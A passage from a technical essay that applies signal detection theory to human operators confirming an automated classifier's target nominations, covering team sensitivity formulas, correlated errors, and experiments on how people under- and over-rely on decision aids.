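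- Nominations are now valid more often than not, so the operator should confirm a little more readily, at c = −0.31. Errors fall to 42.
- A more lenient operator stops fewer false nominations, so the classifier should tighten again. After a few more rounds the adjustments die away. The classifier nominates about 78 targets and 33 non-targets, the operator's criterion is about −0.5, and the pair confirms 71 targets and 12 non-targets, for 41 errors.

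The classifier alone, at its own best setting, makes 48 or 49 errors. Most of the gain over the starting point of 46 came from the first adjustment, and the rest is only an error or two in a thousand. Papastavrou and Athans present these equations as necessary conditions. The best pair of settings must satisfy them, but other pairs can too, so a designer who finds several solutions has to compare their costs.

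A developer can set the classifier's threshold directly, but not an operator's criterion. The equation for β_C is still useful because it works with the operator's actual confirmation rates. If operators confirm 90% of valid nominations and 60% of false ones, the fraction is two thirds, and the classifier should be almost as strict as it would be alone. Measuring how operators behave and setting the classifier accordingly seems safer than setting it for an ideal operator and hoping that training will produce one.

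Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) tested warning thresholds with drivers in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*. They paid drivers on a simulator for safe decisions about when to overtake, and a warning sounded when the probability that the gap was too short passed a threshold. They compared three thresholds: one at which the system never gave a warning, the one that would be best if the system worked alone, and the one that the tandem theory recommends for system and driver together. The threshold for the system alone missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms, while the tandem threshold gave no false alarms but missed some dangerous gaps.

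Drivers did best with the team threshold, as the theory predicts. The lone-detector threshold was still better than no warnings, although four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and tried to pass anyway, possibly because of earlier false alarms. With only ten drivers, the result is modest support for the theory. It also has two possible explanations. The team threshold produced no false alarms, so drivers may have done best with it because they combined evidence as the theory assumes, or because false alarms under the other threshold taught them to stop listening. The model doesn't cover the second explanation, because it derives the operator's trust from the classifier's error rates and not from irritation. For targeting, the direction of the shift matters. The better team threshold was the stricter one here, but in the running example the classifier should be looser in a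 pair than alone. The theory gives no general rule for whether a machine's threshold should be strict or loose, so it has to be calculated for each case.

### Which detector should decide last

Papastavrou and Athans show that the better of two detectors should not always make the final decision. They constructed a pair in which one detector is better at every false-alarm rate, yet the best order depends on the base rate and the costs. In their examples of this kind, the two orders perform almost equally well. In all their numerical tests of detectors with equal-variance normal evidence, putting the better detector last gave the best results. They could not prove this in general, but they did prove it for another family of distributions.

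In a tandem, the last detector uses all its evidence, including how strong it is, but the first contributes only a yes or a no. Less information is therefore lost when the detector with the poorer evidence goes first. In confirmation systems like the running example, the better detector goes first. The classifier, with a d′ of 2.56, reports only a nomination, while the operator, with a d′ of 1.68, uses graded evidence. At a 50% base rate, if the operator first gave a neutral yes or no and the classifier then decided with a threshold suited to each answer, the pair would make about 73 errors per 1,000 objects, compared with 82 in the usual order.

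The operator's contribution to the decision matters as well as the number of errors. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) describe US policy that operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and British policy that no offensive system should attack without a person's involvement. They then ask how much such an operator contributes. Their example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. Its operator makes the final decision and uses two optimal criteria, as in the contingent criterion model.

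Their measure is the share of uncertainty about whether an object will be attacked that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine and 1 if the operator ignores it. In their example, when the machine's and the operator's thresholds are based on the same error costs, the share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. In the running example, the share is about 43% at a base rate of 10% and about 27% at 50%. The same person using the same system therefore has less influence on the outcome where targets are common, purely because a rational operator should agree with the machine more often there.

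In this model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or proceeds unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information and the same choice. Douer and Meyer leave out time pressure, which could make the two arrangements differ a great deal in practice. They also find that an operator who weighs errors very differently from the system's designers should rely on the system less. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of influence rises from under 10% when the two criteria are similar to 40 or 50% when they differ by more than a factor of ten. Some human influence of this kind is a sign that the designer and operator never agreed on how much weight to give a wrongful strike.

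### The most that a pair can gain

Meyer and Kuchar asked how good the best possible pair can be when the aid gives only a yes or a no. For each combination of sensitivities they found the person's best two cutoffs for a given aid threshold, computed the team's d′, and then varied the aid's threshold until that d′ was as high as it would go. A simple expression fits the results closely:

d′(team) ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

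Here d′_H is the human's sensitivity and d′_A is the aid's. The last term is the sensitivity lost by reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or a no. Without that term, the expression would give the sensitivity of a pair in which the human also saw the strength of the aid's evidence. The expression is a fit to calculations rather than a theorem. Meyer and Kuchar chose the coefficient to match their computed values, and the expression accounts for 99.7% of the variance in them.

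For the running example, the formula gives a team d′ of 2.85, against 2.56 for the classifier alone. The full model gives slightly less, 2.78 at a base rate of 50% and 2.80 at 10%, with the classifier's threshold adjusted for each. In Meyer and Kuchar's own cases, the formula errs slightly in both directions. For a person with a d′ of 1, it gives 2.10 with an aid of 2, where they computed 2.06, and 1.05 with an aid of 0.5, where they computed 1.08. The formula shouldn't be used when one detector is much weaker than the other. If the weaker one's d′ is less than three tenths of the stronger one's, the formula puts the best team below its better member, which is impossible because a team that combines its evidence optimally could always ignore the weaker source.

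The gain from combining an operator and a classifier is greatest when they are about equally sensitive. An operator as sensitive as the classifier would raise the team's d′ from 2.56 to 3.34. An operator with a d′ of 1 would raise it only to 2.61 by the formula, and the full calculation shows even less benefit. At a 50% base rate, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, perfect use of that operator's judgment would remove about one of the classifier's 100 errors per 1,000 objects. A misplaced criterion could easily add more errors than that. In a pair this uneven, the operator has to be justified by something other than detection, such as knowledge that the classifier lacks or the authority to call off an attack.

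As classifiers improve and operators don't, more pairs will become uneven. The team will get better, but the operator will account for less of what it can do. With the operator's d′ at 1.68, the formula shows that raising the classifier's d′ from 2.56 to 3.5 shrinks the best possible gain from 0.28 to about 0.15.

### What the ideal operator takes for granted

These optima assume that the operator's evidence is just as good after a nomination as without one, and that only the criterion changes. An experiment published by Papastavrou and Lehto in 1995 casts some doubt on that. According to Meyer and Kuchar's summary, a person and an alerting system together did better than either alone, and people seemed to work on two different ROC curves, depending on whether an alert was present. One explanation is that they looked more carefully after an alert.

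A confirmation system may improve the operator's sensitivity (d′), because the operator can spend all the available time on 180 nominations instead of 1,000 objects. If closer inspection raised d′ on nominations from 1.68 to 2, the neutral operator would confirm 76 targets and 14 non-targets instead of 72 and 18. But an operator who expects the machine to be right may look less carefully, which would lower sensitivity while the criterion also becomes more lenient. A trial that records only the operator's unaided performance will not detect either change.

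It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether people use two criteria at all. Bartlett and McCarley observe that any strategy that makes people agree with the aid more often will look like a shift of criterion. Suppose that an operator judges each object alone and, on disagreeing with the classifier, tosses a coin to decide whose judgment stands. After a nomination, this operator confirms 90% of valid targets and 60% of non-targets. The standard formula puts the criterion at −0.77, which suggests that the operator has become more lenient, although the operator's own threshold has not moved. The coin tosses also add noise, which lowers d′ on nominated objects from 1.68 to 1.03, so researchers could detect the strategy from d′ but not from the shift in c alone.

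Bartlett and McCarley's other objection is that the model can't predict aided performance in advance once it allows for people shifting their criteria too little. With optimal criteria, a designer can calculate that performance from the two detectors' rates and the base rate. Without them, each criterion must be estimated from the same data that the model is supposed to explain, and the model can then describe almost any level of performance.

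## Upper limits set by graded evidence and by correlated errors

In the contingent criterion model, the operator sees only the classifier's yes-or-no output, and the best results calculated so far also assume that the two make unrelated errors. The pair could do better if the operator could see how strong the classifier's evidence was, but will do worse if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In the running example, a moderate overlap in errors lowers performance more than graded evidence raises it.

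### What a yes or no leaves out

A nomination in the running example has an even chance of being valid, but the scores behind the 180 nominations vary widely. In the equal-variance model, a score x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves has a likelihood ratio of e to the power d′x. A score that barely clears the threshold therefore leaves the starting odds of 1 to 9 unchanged. A score at the peak of the target curve multiplies them by about 27, to roughly 3 to 1.

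Splitting the nominations at the score where the likelihood ratio is 9 would give a lower-scoring group of 99 with 24 targets and a higher-scoring group of 81 with 66. Fewer than one in four nominations in the lower group are targets, compared with about four in five in the higher group, but the yes-or-no report does not distinguish between the two groups.

The classifier's verdict also exaggerates small differences near the threshold. Two objects that score just above and just below it are almost equally likely to be targets, but an operator who sees only the verdicts has to treat the odds that the first is a target as 81 times the odds for the second.

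If the screen showed the classifier's score, the operator could set a separate criterion for each object. The operator would be justified in confirming a high-scoring object that looks only vaguely like a launcher, but would need a much clearer view of one with a marginal score.

### Adding the evidence together

In *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, Sorkin and Dai (1994) derived the highest detection performance a group can reach, given each member's sensitivity. Bartlett and McCarley apply the result to an operator and an automated aid. For two independent detectors, the derivation needs only the rules for the mean and variance of a weighted sum. Jones (2016) sets out these rules in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*.

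Measure each detector's evidence in its own standard deviations, so that the operator's two curves are d′_H apart and the classifier's are d′_A apart. Multiply the operator's evidence by a weight a_H and the classifier's by a_A, then add the results. The distance between the target and non-target means of the sum is a_H d′_H + a_A d′_A. Its variance is a_H² + a_A², because the variances of independent quantities add after each is multiplied by the square of its weight. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

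d′(team) = (a_H d′_H + a_A d′_A) / √(a_H² + a_A²)

With equal weights this becomes the uniform weighting model, which Bartlett and McCarley credit to Sorkin, Hays and West (2001):

d′(team) = (d′_H + d′_A) / √2

The formula reaches its maximum when each weight is proportional to that detector's sensitivity. The numerator is then d′_H² + d′_A² and the denominator is the square root of the same quantity, which leaves the optimal weighting model:

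d′(team) = √(d′_H² + d′_A²)

Comparing the optimally weighted sum with a threshold is the best possible way to decide, because that sum is the log likelihood ratio of all the evidence the pair has. When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. For each detector, that logarithm is its sensitivity times its evidence, measured from the midpoint.

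In the running example, optimal weighting gives the classifier about 60% of the weight and the operator 40%, which produces a team d′ of 3.07. Equal weights produce 3.00. A yes-or-no aid with a well-set threshold allows about 2.85 by Meyer and Kuchar's approximation. The classifier alone has a d′ of 2.56.

At a base rate of 10%, if misses and false alarms count equally, the optimally weighted pair would confirm 79 targets and 11 non-targets, for 32 errors per 1,000 objects. The best yes-or-no arrangement makes about 40 errors, even if the operator can also pick out targets that the classifier missed. The classifier alone makes 48 or 49. When half the objects are targets, the three error counts are 63, 82 and 100. In principle, graded evidence roughly doubles the number of classifier errors this operator can prevent. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, however, people did about equally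 well with graded and yes-or-no aids.

Researchers usually express such comparisons as efficiency, the square of the observed d′ divided by the square of the ideal one. Hays (1995) explains in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* that the values are squared because the ideal d′² is proportional to the signal's energy in many perception experiments. An efficiency of 0.60 then means an ideal observer would need only 60% of the energy to do as well. In the running example, the efficiencies relative to optimal weighting are about 0.86 for the best yes-or-no arrangement and 0.96 for equal weighting.

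Equal weighting works poorly when the operator and classifier have uneven sensitivity. If the operator's d′ is less than about 41% of the classifier's, equal weighting makes the pair worse than the classifier alone. For this classifier, that threshold is a d′ of about 1.06. Adding an operator with a d′ of 1 would raise d′ from the classifier's own level to 2.75 with optimal weights, but lower it to 2.52 with equal weights.

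Jones compares fourteen models of how an observer might use two sources and finds that quite different strategies often predict similar sensitivity. The predictions in this example, 3.07 and 3.00, are so close that a trial would have to measure team d′ to within a few hundredths to tell whether its operators gave the classifier extra weight or treated it as an equal. He also warns that the ideal depends on the assumptions used to calculate it, so human performance in one study can exceed the ideal calculated in another.

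### Evidence that shares its noise

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this case. Two detectors that view the same image are both affected by its blur, shadow and camouflage, so an object that misleads one tends to mislead the other.

In Sorkin and Dai's model, as Hays restates it, each member's evidence contains some noise of its own and some that it shares with others. The correlation ρ is the shared variance divided by the total variance, within either class of object. For an operator and a classifier, their equation for the ideal group reduces to

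d′(team)² = (d′_H² + d′_A² − 2ρ d′_H d′_A) / (1 − ρ²)

Setting ρ to zero gives the earlier formula. The next table applies the equation to the running example. The errors are for a base rate of 10% and equal costs, with the best weights and threshold.

| Correlation of evidence, ρ | Team d′ with the best weights | Team d′ with equal weights | Errors per 1,000 with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
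| 0 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 2.86 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 47 |
| 0.66 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 48 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.3 between the operator's and classifier's errors removes about two thirds of the gain in d′ from adding the operator. The pair then makes more errors than the 40 expected with a yes-or-no aid and independent errors. With equal weights, the pair performs worse than the classifier alone once ρ exceeds about 0.37.

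In the bottom row the operator adds nothing, which happens whenever ρ equals the weaker sensitivity divided by the stronger, here 1.68/2.56, or 0.66. Putting ρ = d′_H/d′_A into the equation makes the numerator d′_A² − d′_H² and the denominator that same quantity divided by d′_A², so the team's d′ equals d′_A. The operator still tells targets from non-targets with a d′ of 1.68, but the classifier's score already contains all the useful information in that judgement.

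When the noise is correlated, the operator's best weight is proportional to d′_H − ρ d′_A, which reaches zero at ρ = d′_H/d′_A and then turns negative. Beyond that point, the formula gives a team d′ that rises again, to about 2.93 at a correlation of 0.9. This happens because the operator's evidence has become mostly a measure of the shared noise, which an ideal combiner could subtract from the classifier's score. In practice, this would mean treating the operator's conviction that an object is a target as a reason to doubt the classifier. A designer can reasonably treat the gain as zero once ρ reaches d′_H/d′_A.

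Correlation also changes which classifier is the better partner. A classifier with a d′ of 2.16 and errors independent of the operator's would give the pair a limit of 2.74, the same as the original classifier gives at a correlation of 0.3. At a neutral threshold, the weaker classifier would have a hit rate of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, so it would perform worse than the original in any test of the classifiers alone. Hays attributes a similar idea to Hogarth, who suggested in 1978 that a group may gain from adding a member who lowers the correlation between members, even if the new member is not the best observer.

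Hays tested the model with eight students, who judged, alone and in groups of various sizes, whether nine gauges shown for about a third of a second displayed a signal or noise. In some conditions the readings shown to different members had a correlation of 0.25. For two equally good members, that correlation should cut the ideal gain in d′ over one person from 41% to 26%. As the model predicts, the groups' sensitivity fell as correlation rose and grew with the number of members. When some members had more reliable readings, the groups gave those members more weight. The experiment supports the model, but because the members were people who could discuss each decision, it does not show that an operator would weight a machine's score as sensibly.

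### Verdicts that go wrong together

For a system that passes on only nominations, the relevant correlation is between the two yes-or-no verdicts. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined this problem for radiologists who read breast X-rays with a program that highlights suspicious features. They write the probability that person and program both miss a feature as the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance. The same algebra applies to confirmations. If r is the correlation between the verdicts within a class, the both-yes rule becomes

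H(team) = H_C × H_O + r √[H_C(1 − H_C) × H_O(1 − H_O)]

F(team) = F_C × F_O + r √[F_C(1 − F_C) × F_O(1 − F_O)]

In the running example, the square root is 0.12 for both classes. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 0.036 to each rate. The hit rate rises from 0.72 to 0.756, and the false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.056. Because there are nine times as many non-targets, the same addition has very different effects on the counts:

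| | Independent verdicts | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets confirmed (of 100) | 72 | 76 |
| Non-targets confirmed (of 900) | 18 | 50 |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 40% |
| Total errors | 46 | 75 |
| Team d′ | 2.64 | 2.28 |

The operator and the classifier are each as accurate as before. The operator still mistakes 20% of all non-targets for targets, but these mistakes now fall disproportionately on objects the classifier nominated. The operator confirms 56% of false nominations. A confirmation multiplies the odds that a nomination is valid by only 1.5, compared with 4 when the verdicts are independent.

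The pair is also now clearly worse than its classifier. The classifier alone would find 83 or 84 targets if its threshold were raised to pass the same 50 non-targets, while the pair finds 76. Under independence the pair had a slightly higher d′ than the classifier, but a correlation of about 0.04 is enough to remove that advantage.

Under the both-yes rule, the pair loses a target if either member misses it, so they lose fewer targets when their misses overlap. With correlated verdicts, the pair finds four more targets. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, these extra hits exactly offset the extra false confirmations, and the weighted total stays at 270. The harm from correlation under this rule therefore depends on how much a false confirmation matters, and in targeting it matters a great deal.

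A correlation of 0.3 between verdicts implies a closer connection than a correlation of 0.3 between the evidence behind them. If the evidence is normally distributed, verdicts at these thresholds reach a correlation of 0.3 only when the evidence has a correlation of about 0.56. At that level, even ideal weighting of graded evidence would give a d′ of 2.58, barely above the classifier's 2.56. An evidence correlation of 0.3 produces a verdict correlation of about 0.14 and 33 false confirmations. Using a correlation from a published study therefore requires knowing whether it was measured between verdicts or between evidence.

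A small correlation between verdicts can still matter. Among the security-screening images that should have been cleared, the correlation between the inspectors' verdicts and the contraband model's was only about 0.11, but they shared about twice as many false alarms as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Strigini and colleagues point out that a person's and a program's errors can be correlated even when they judge each case separately, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that half of the 900 non-targets are lookalikes, such as decoys. The classifier wrongly nominates 18% of the lookalikes and 2% of the rest, while the operator mistakes 36% of the lookalikes and 4% of the rest for targets. Their overall false-alarm rates are still 0.10 and 0.20. The two err independently on each object, but together they now confirm about 30 non-targets instead of 18, nearly all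 of them lookalikes. Hiding the classifier's verdict from the operator would not reduce this number.

The covariance can also be negative if each member is good at what the other finds hard. Strigini and colleagues note that a program that excelled at detecting the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. They are less confident that anyone can measure the covariance, and they doubt that readers' judgements stay the same once the program has marked the film.

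### An experiment that varied the overlap

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, manipulated the overlap directly. Participants worked with an automated alarm to watch a system for abnormal states. The person and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The experimenters also varied how readily each reported a problem, and had participants perform an easy or difficult tracking task at the same time.

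The combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as their information became more dependent, which is the direction the equations predict. The alarm did not always do more good than harm, especially when dependence was high. The equations do not predict this, because an ideal operator could ignore an alarm that added nothing. People who were also doing a tracking task evidently could not use it so selectively. Participants also shifted their criterion less than was optimal, according to Bartlett and McCarley.

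Elvers and Elrif think the more dependent conditions are probably closer to real life. If so, experiments such as Bartlett and McCarley's, in which the aid's errors are independent by design, give the operator and aid together a better chance of outperforming either one alone than they would have when both examine the same satellite image.

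## Experiments that compare aided observers with the models

Bartlett and McCarley's experiments and several later ones measured how much people gain by combining their judgement with an aid's output. On average, people with a good aid do better than they would alone, but worse than if they had copied its answers.

### Predicting aided performance in advance

The researcher first measures each person's hit and false-alarm rates without the aid, and sets the aid's own rates. The formulas use these four rates to predict the team's d′ for each way of combining the two judgements. The researcher then compares the predictions with the d′ that the same person achieves with the aid. The researcher does not adjust the predictions to fit the aided results, so the predictions can turn out wrong.

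A simpler test would compare people with and without the aid, but it can make a poor result look good. In the running example, when half the objects are targets, the unaided operator makes 200 errors per 1,000 objects. An aided operator who makes 150 has improved by a quarter but still makes 50 more errors than the classifier would alone.

A weakness of this method is that if the aid makes people look at objects less carefully, the resulting loss in performance will look like a failure to combine the judgements well.

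Both-yes, contingent criteria and optimal weighting are all fairly high standards. Bartlett and McCarley added three lower ones, two of which come from research on pairs of people making decisions together. Under *best decides*, whichever of the operator and the aid is more sensitive makes every decision, so a less sensitive operator copies the aid. Under *coin flip*, the operator judges each object independently, and any disagreement with the aid is settled at random.

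Under *probability matching*, the operator also settles disagreements at random, but defers to the aid with a probability equal to the aid's accuracy. The name comes from a habit people show in guessing games. Someone who learns that a light comes on at the left nine times in ten may guess left nine times in ten and be right 82% of the time, although always guessing left would be right 90% of the time.

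If the classifier is the more sensitive of the two, one pair of formulas covers all three strategies, with q as the share of disagreements in which the operator gives way:

H(team) = q × H_C + (1 − q) × H_O

F(team) = q × F_C + (1 − q) × F_O

In the best-decides model, q is 1. In the coin-flip model it is 0.5, and in the probability-matching model it is the aid's accuracy, here 0.90. In the running example, the operator and the classifier disagree about 260 of every 1,000 objects, and the classifier is right about 180 of those. Under best decides, the operator always defers to the classifier and makes the same 100 errors, for a d′ of 2.56. Under probability matching, the operator overrules the classifier in one disagreement in ten, chosen at random, which adds 10 errors and lowers d′ to 2.45. Under coin flip, the operator overrules it in half of them, which adds 50 errors and lowers d′ to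 2.07.

### Three experiments with dot images

Bartlett and McCarley recruited 40 people for their first experiment, 37 for the second and 36 for the third, all from Flinders University in Australia. Their average age was about 21 or 22. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into a blue strain and an orange one. In each image, every pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour and a 48% chance of being the other. The aid supposedly tested the sample's chemistry.

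Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could overrule it. Its verdict appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed on the screen until they answered. After every answer they learned whether they were right. Each person practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid, then was tested on 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. In the first and third experiments, a number beside the verdict showed how strong the aid's evidence was. In the third, participants also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

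These conditions are easier than those in targeting, where an operator may have no reliable figure for the classifier's accuracy, may be short of time, and will often never learn whether a confirmed object was a valid target.

Across the three experiments, the aid raised participants' d′ by an average of 0.54. The next table compares their aided d′ with each strategy's prediction. The last column gives each strategy's d′ in the running example when half the objects are targets.

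| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ | d′ in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.00 | 3.07 |
| Equal weighting | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Optimal contingent criteria | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| Either may say yes | 0.46 | 2.64 |
| Best decides | 0.29 | 2.56 |
| Probability matching | 0.11 | 2.45 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 | 2.07 |

Aided participants did better than the coin flip model predicts and worse than the best decides model predicts. Probability matching came closest to their average, although the pooled data were only just compatible with it. The hit and false-alarm rates show that participants were wrong about 16% of the time alone and about 10% of the time with the aid. The aid by itself was wrong 7% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have outscored the average participant.

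The strength ratings made no detectable difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that supplied ratings, and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Difficulty in finding the right weights can't explain this, since using equal weights instead would have lowered d′ by less than a tenth of a unit. Participants could also have used the ratings without any arithmetic, by deferring to the aid when its rating was high and trusting themselves when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the ratings to save effort, and Bartlett reports in her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), that changing the format of the ratings did not help.

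The point system did not detectably help either. The gain in d′ was 0.10 larger than in the first experiment, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Five points in a game are also a weak incentive, so this result is weak evidence of how people would behave if an error could kill someone.

In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) compared people using an aid (d′ = 3) with pairs of people working together. The pairs came substantially closer to their own best possible performance than the aided people did. This may be because two people can tell each other how sure they are and argue about a doubtful case, but the comparison doesn't establish why the pairs did better.

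### How often people overruled the aid

Probability matching predicted d′ best, but participants were not using it. Someone using it would overrule the aid in only 7% of disagreements, and participants overruled it much more often. Their estimated criteria averaged −0.54 when the aid indicated orange, which counted as "yes" in this task, and +0.60 when it indicated blue. The optimal criteria were −1.19 and +1.19, so participants shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

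The running example again assumes that half the objects are targets and that the operator can see every object, including those the classifier passed over. Out of 1,000 objects, the classifier judges 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. To show the effect of a half-sized shift, the next table lists how often an operator would overrule the classifier under different strategies. Each figure is rounded separately.

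| Operator's strategy | Wrong verdicts overruled | Correct verdicts overruled | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the classifier | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Use the best criteria | 32 | 14 | 82 |
| Move the criteria half as far as is best | 57 | 61 | 103 |
| Probability matching | 8 | 18 | 110 |
| Coin flip | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Ignore the classifier | 80 | 180 | 200 |

An operator who moves only half as far as is optimal performs slightly worse than the classifier alone, losing all the benefit of combining the two judgements. Yet this operator catches 57 of the classifier's errors, while the ideal operator catches only 32. Assessing human oversight by counting the machine errors that people catch would therefore favour the worse operator, and would give the highest rating to an operator who ignored the classifier completely.

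Psychologists call this kind of underuse *disuse*, and they call following an aid uncritically, as the artillery targeter may have done, *misuse*.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

To find out how participants used the aid, Bartlett and McCarley fitted two more flexible models. The first was a contingent criterion model that estimated each participant's two criteria from the data instead of setting them at the optimum. In the second, each participant deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share could differ between participants.

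They compared the fits using a score that falls as a model matches the data more closely and rises with the model's complexity, so lower is better. A difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence. The criterion model scored 2375 and the best version of the deferral model scored 2374. The best-decides model and the either-yes rule fit much worse, scoring 2652 and 4120.

The two leading models are hard to tell apart because both describe people who agree with the aid more often than they would by chance but less often than they should. Someone who shifts a criterion overrules the aid when their own evidence is strong, whereas someone who defers at a fixed rate is as likely to overrule it when barely convinced as when certain. Participants reported a colour but not their confidence, and the researchers could not compare easy images with hard ones because all the images were generated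 with the same 52% setting.

The data also contained little information about each person, because an aid that is right 93% of the time makes only about seven errors in 100 images, and how people respond to those errors is important evidence of their strategy. The deferral model was also flexible. It fitted best when participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, so one person's rate gave no information about anyone else's.

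Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion model. They think it unlikely that people have no shared tendency at all, and under this model participants showed a consistent one, generally moving their criteria too little. People also adjust too little in other detection tasks. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on plausibility and don't rule out that the same person uses both strategies.

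Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* by varying the difficulty of the task. In two experiments, participants judged whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise. The average signal and noise readings were far apart for some participants and closer together for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes accept the aid's answer.

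The distinction matters for a system that kills people. If the classifier nominates a school bus that any operator would recognise, an operator who only shifts a criterion will almost certainly reject it, because the contrary evidence is overwhelming. An operator who accepts some nominations without weighing the evidence will confirm the bus just as often as a doubtful case. Average error rates do not distinguish the two kinds of operator, but a test with some obvious non-targets among the nominations could.

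### Better aids and harder tasks

In another experiment in Bartlett's thesis, people did the dot task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. However, people used the 60% aid most efficiently, relative to the best possible combination of person and aid. Bartlett explains that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so people who underuse every aid come close to the optimum when the aid is poor.

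The operator in the running example, with a d′ of 1.68, would still have an efficiency of 0.92 relative to optimal weighting after completely ignoring a 60% aid. The efficiency would fall to 0.40 with an 85% aid and 0.19 with a 96% aid. High efficiency in a trial of a weak classifier is therefore no evidence that operators will use a strong one well.

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) assigned 127 participants to different combinations of aid reliability and task difficulty. Aided performance was below the optimum throughout, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They conclude that people fail to rely more on an aid when it improves or when they need it more.

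The contingent criterion model can explain why this failure becomes so damaging. In the next table, the operator always shifts the criterion by 0.65 toward the classifier's verdict, half the best shift in the first row. The operator sees every object, and half of the objects are targets.

| Classifier's accuracy | Operator's d′ | Errors per 1,000 with the best criteria | Errors with the unchanged shift | Errors from copying the classifier |
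|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.68 | 82 | 103 | 100 |
| 96% | 1.68 | 37 | 82 | 40 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 99 | 168 | 100 |
| 96% | 1.00 | 40 | 142 | 40 |

The undersized shift adds 45 errors with the better classifier, compared with 21 with the original one. It adds 69 with the less sensitive operator and more than 100 when both change. In the table, the operator does not adapt at all, which is probably too pessimistic. Even so, the table matches the direction of the experimental results and shows that improving a classifier may reduce the pair's errors much less than the classifier's own. In the first two rows, upgrading the classifier removes 60 of its own errors but only 21 of the pair's.

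Another explanation for disuse is that false alarms annoy people until they stop listening, as may have happened with the drivers who ignored collision warnings. For her thesis, Bartlett varied whether a 95%-reliable aid in a simulated baggage-screening task tended to miss targets or raise false alarms. She found no evidence that false alarms harmed people's performance more than misses did, contrary to some earlier studies. Any general reluctance to rely on an imperfect aid therefore doesn't seem to depend on false alarms alone.

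### Baggage and faces

Dot images require no search or recognition, so people might use an aid better in a more natural task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) asked participants to decide whether coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags contained a knife. Participants worked both alone and with a 93%-reliable aid that gave its verdict in words. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared relative to the image, how predictable the target's appearance was, and how common targets were.

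None of these changes made much difference, and performance was worse than in the dot task. Performance came closest to coin flip, the least efficient strategy the researchers tested. In the running example, that would mean 150 errors per 1,000 objects, compared with 100 for the classifier alone. This result is discouraging for targeting because finding a knife in a suitcase is more like finding a launcher in a satellite image than judging a square of coloured dots is.

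Boskemper and colleagues found similar performance across their experiments, so the timing result gives designers no reason to expect much improvement from hiding the classifier's verdict until the operator has looked at the image, or from showing it first.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, for which some participants first saw the decision of a simulated recognition system. In most of the experiments, the simulated system erred on the pairs that were most misleading for a real neural network.

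The best system had a d′ of 3.96 and was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, while the worst had a d′ of 0.24 and was right 55% of the time. With systems that were more than 90% accurate, participants clearly improved on their own baseline, but on average they consistently did worse than the system alone. Telling them how accurate the system was did not eliminate this shortfall.

In the last experiment, one of the systems had a d′ of 2.62 and made its errors only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly when working alone. Such a system and its users should be close to an ideal partnership, each strong where the other is weak, as Strigini and colleagues had hoped for in breast screening. Participants still often accepted the system's errors (misuse) and overruled many of its correct verdicts (disuse). Because the same group did both on the same task, telling operators to trust the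 machine more, or less, would reduce one problem but worsen the other.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data from all five experiments with the same kind of benchmarks as in the dot task. Aided performance again fell closest to the least efficient strategies. The finding therefore holds for perceptual judgement, visual search, face matching and the numerical readings that Tikhomirov and colleagues used. But many of the same researchers worked on these studies, so laboratories with other methods could usefully repeat them.

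### Would trained operators do better?

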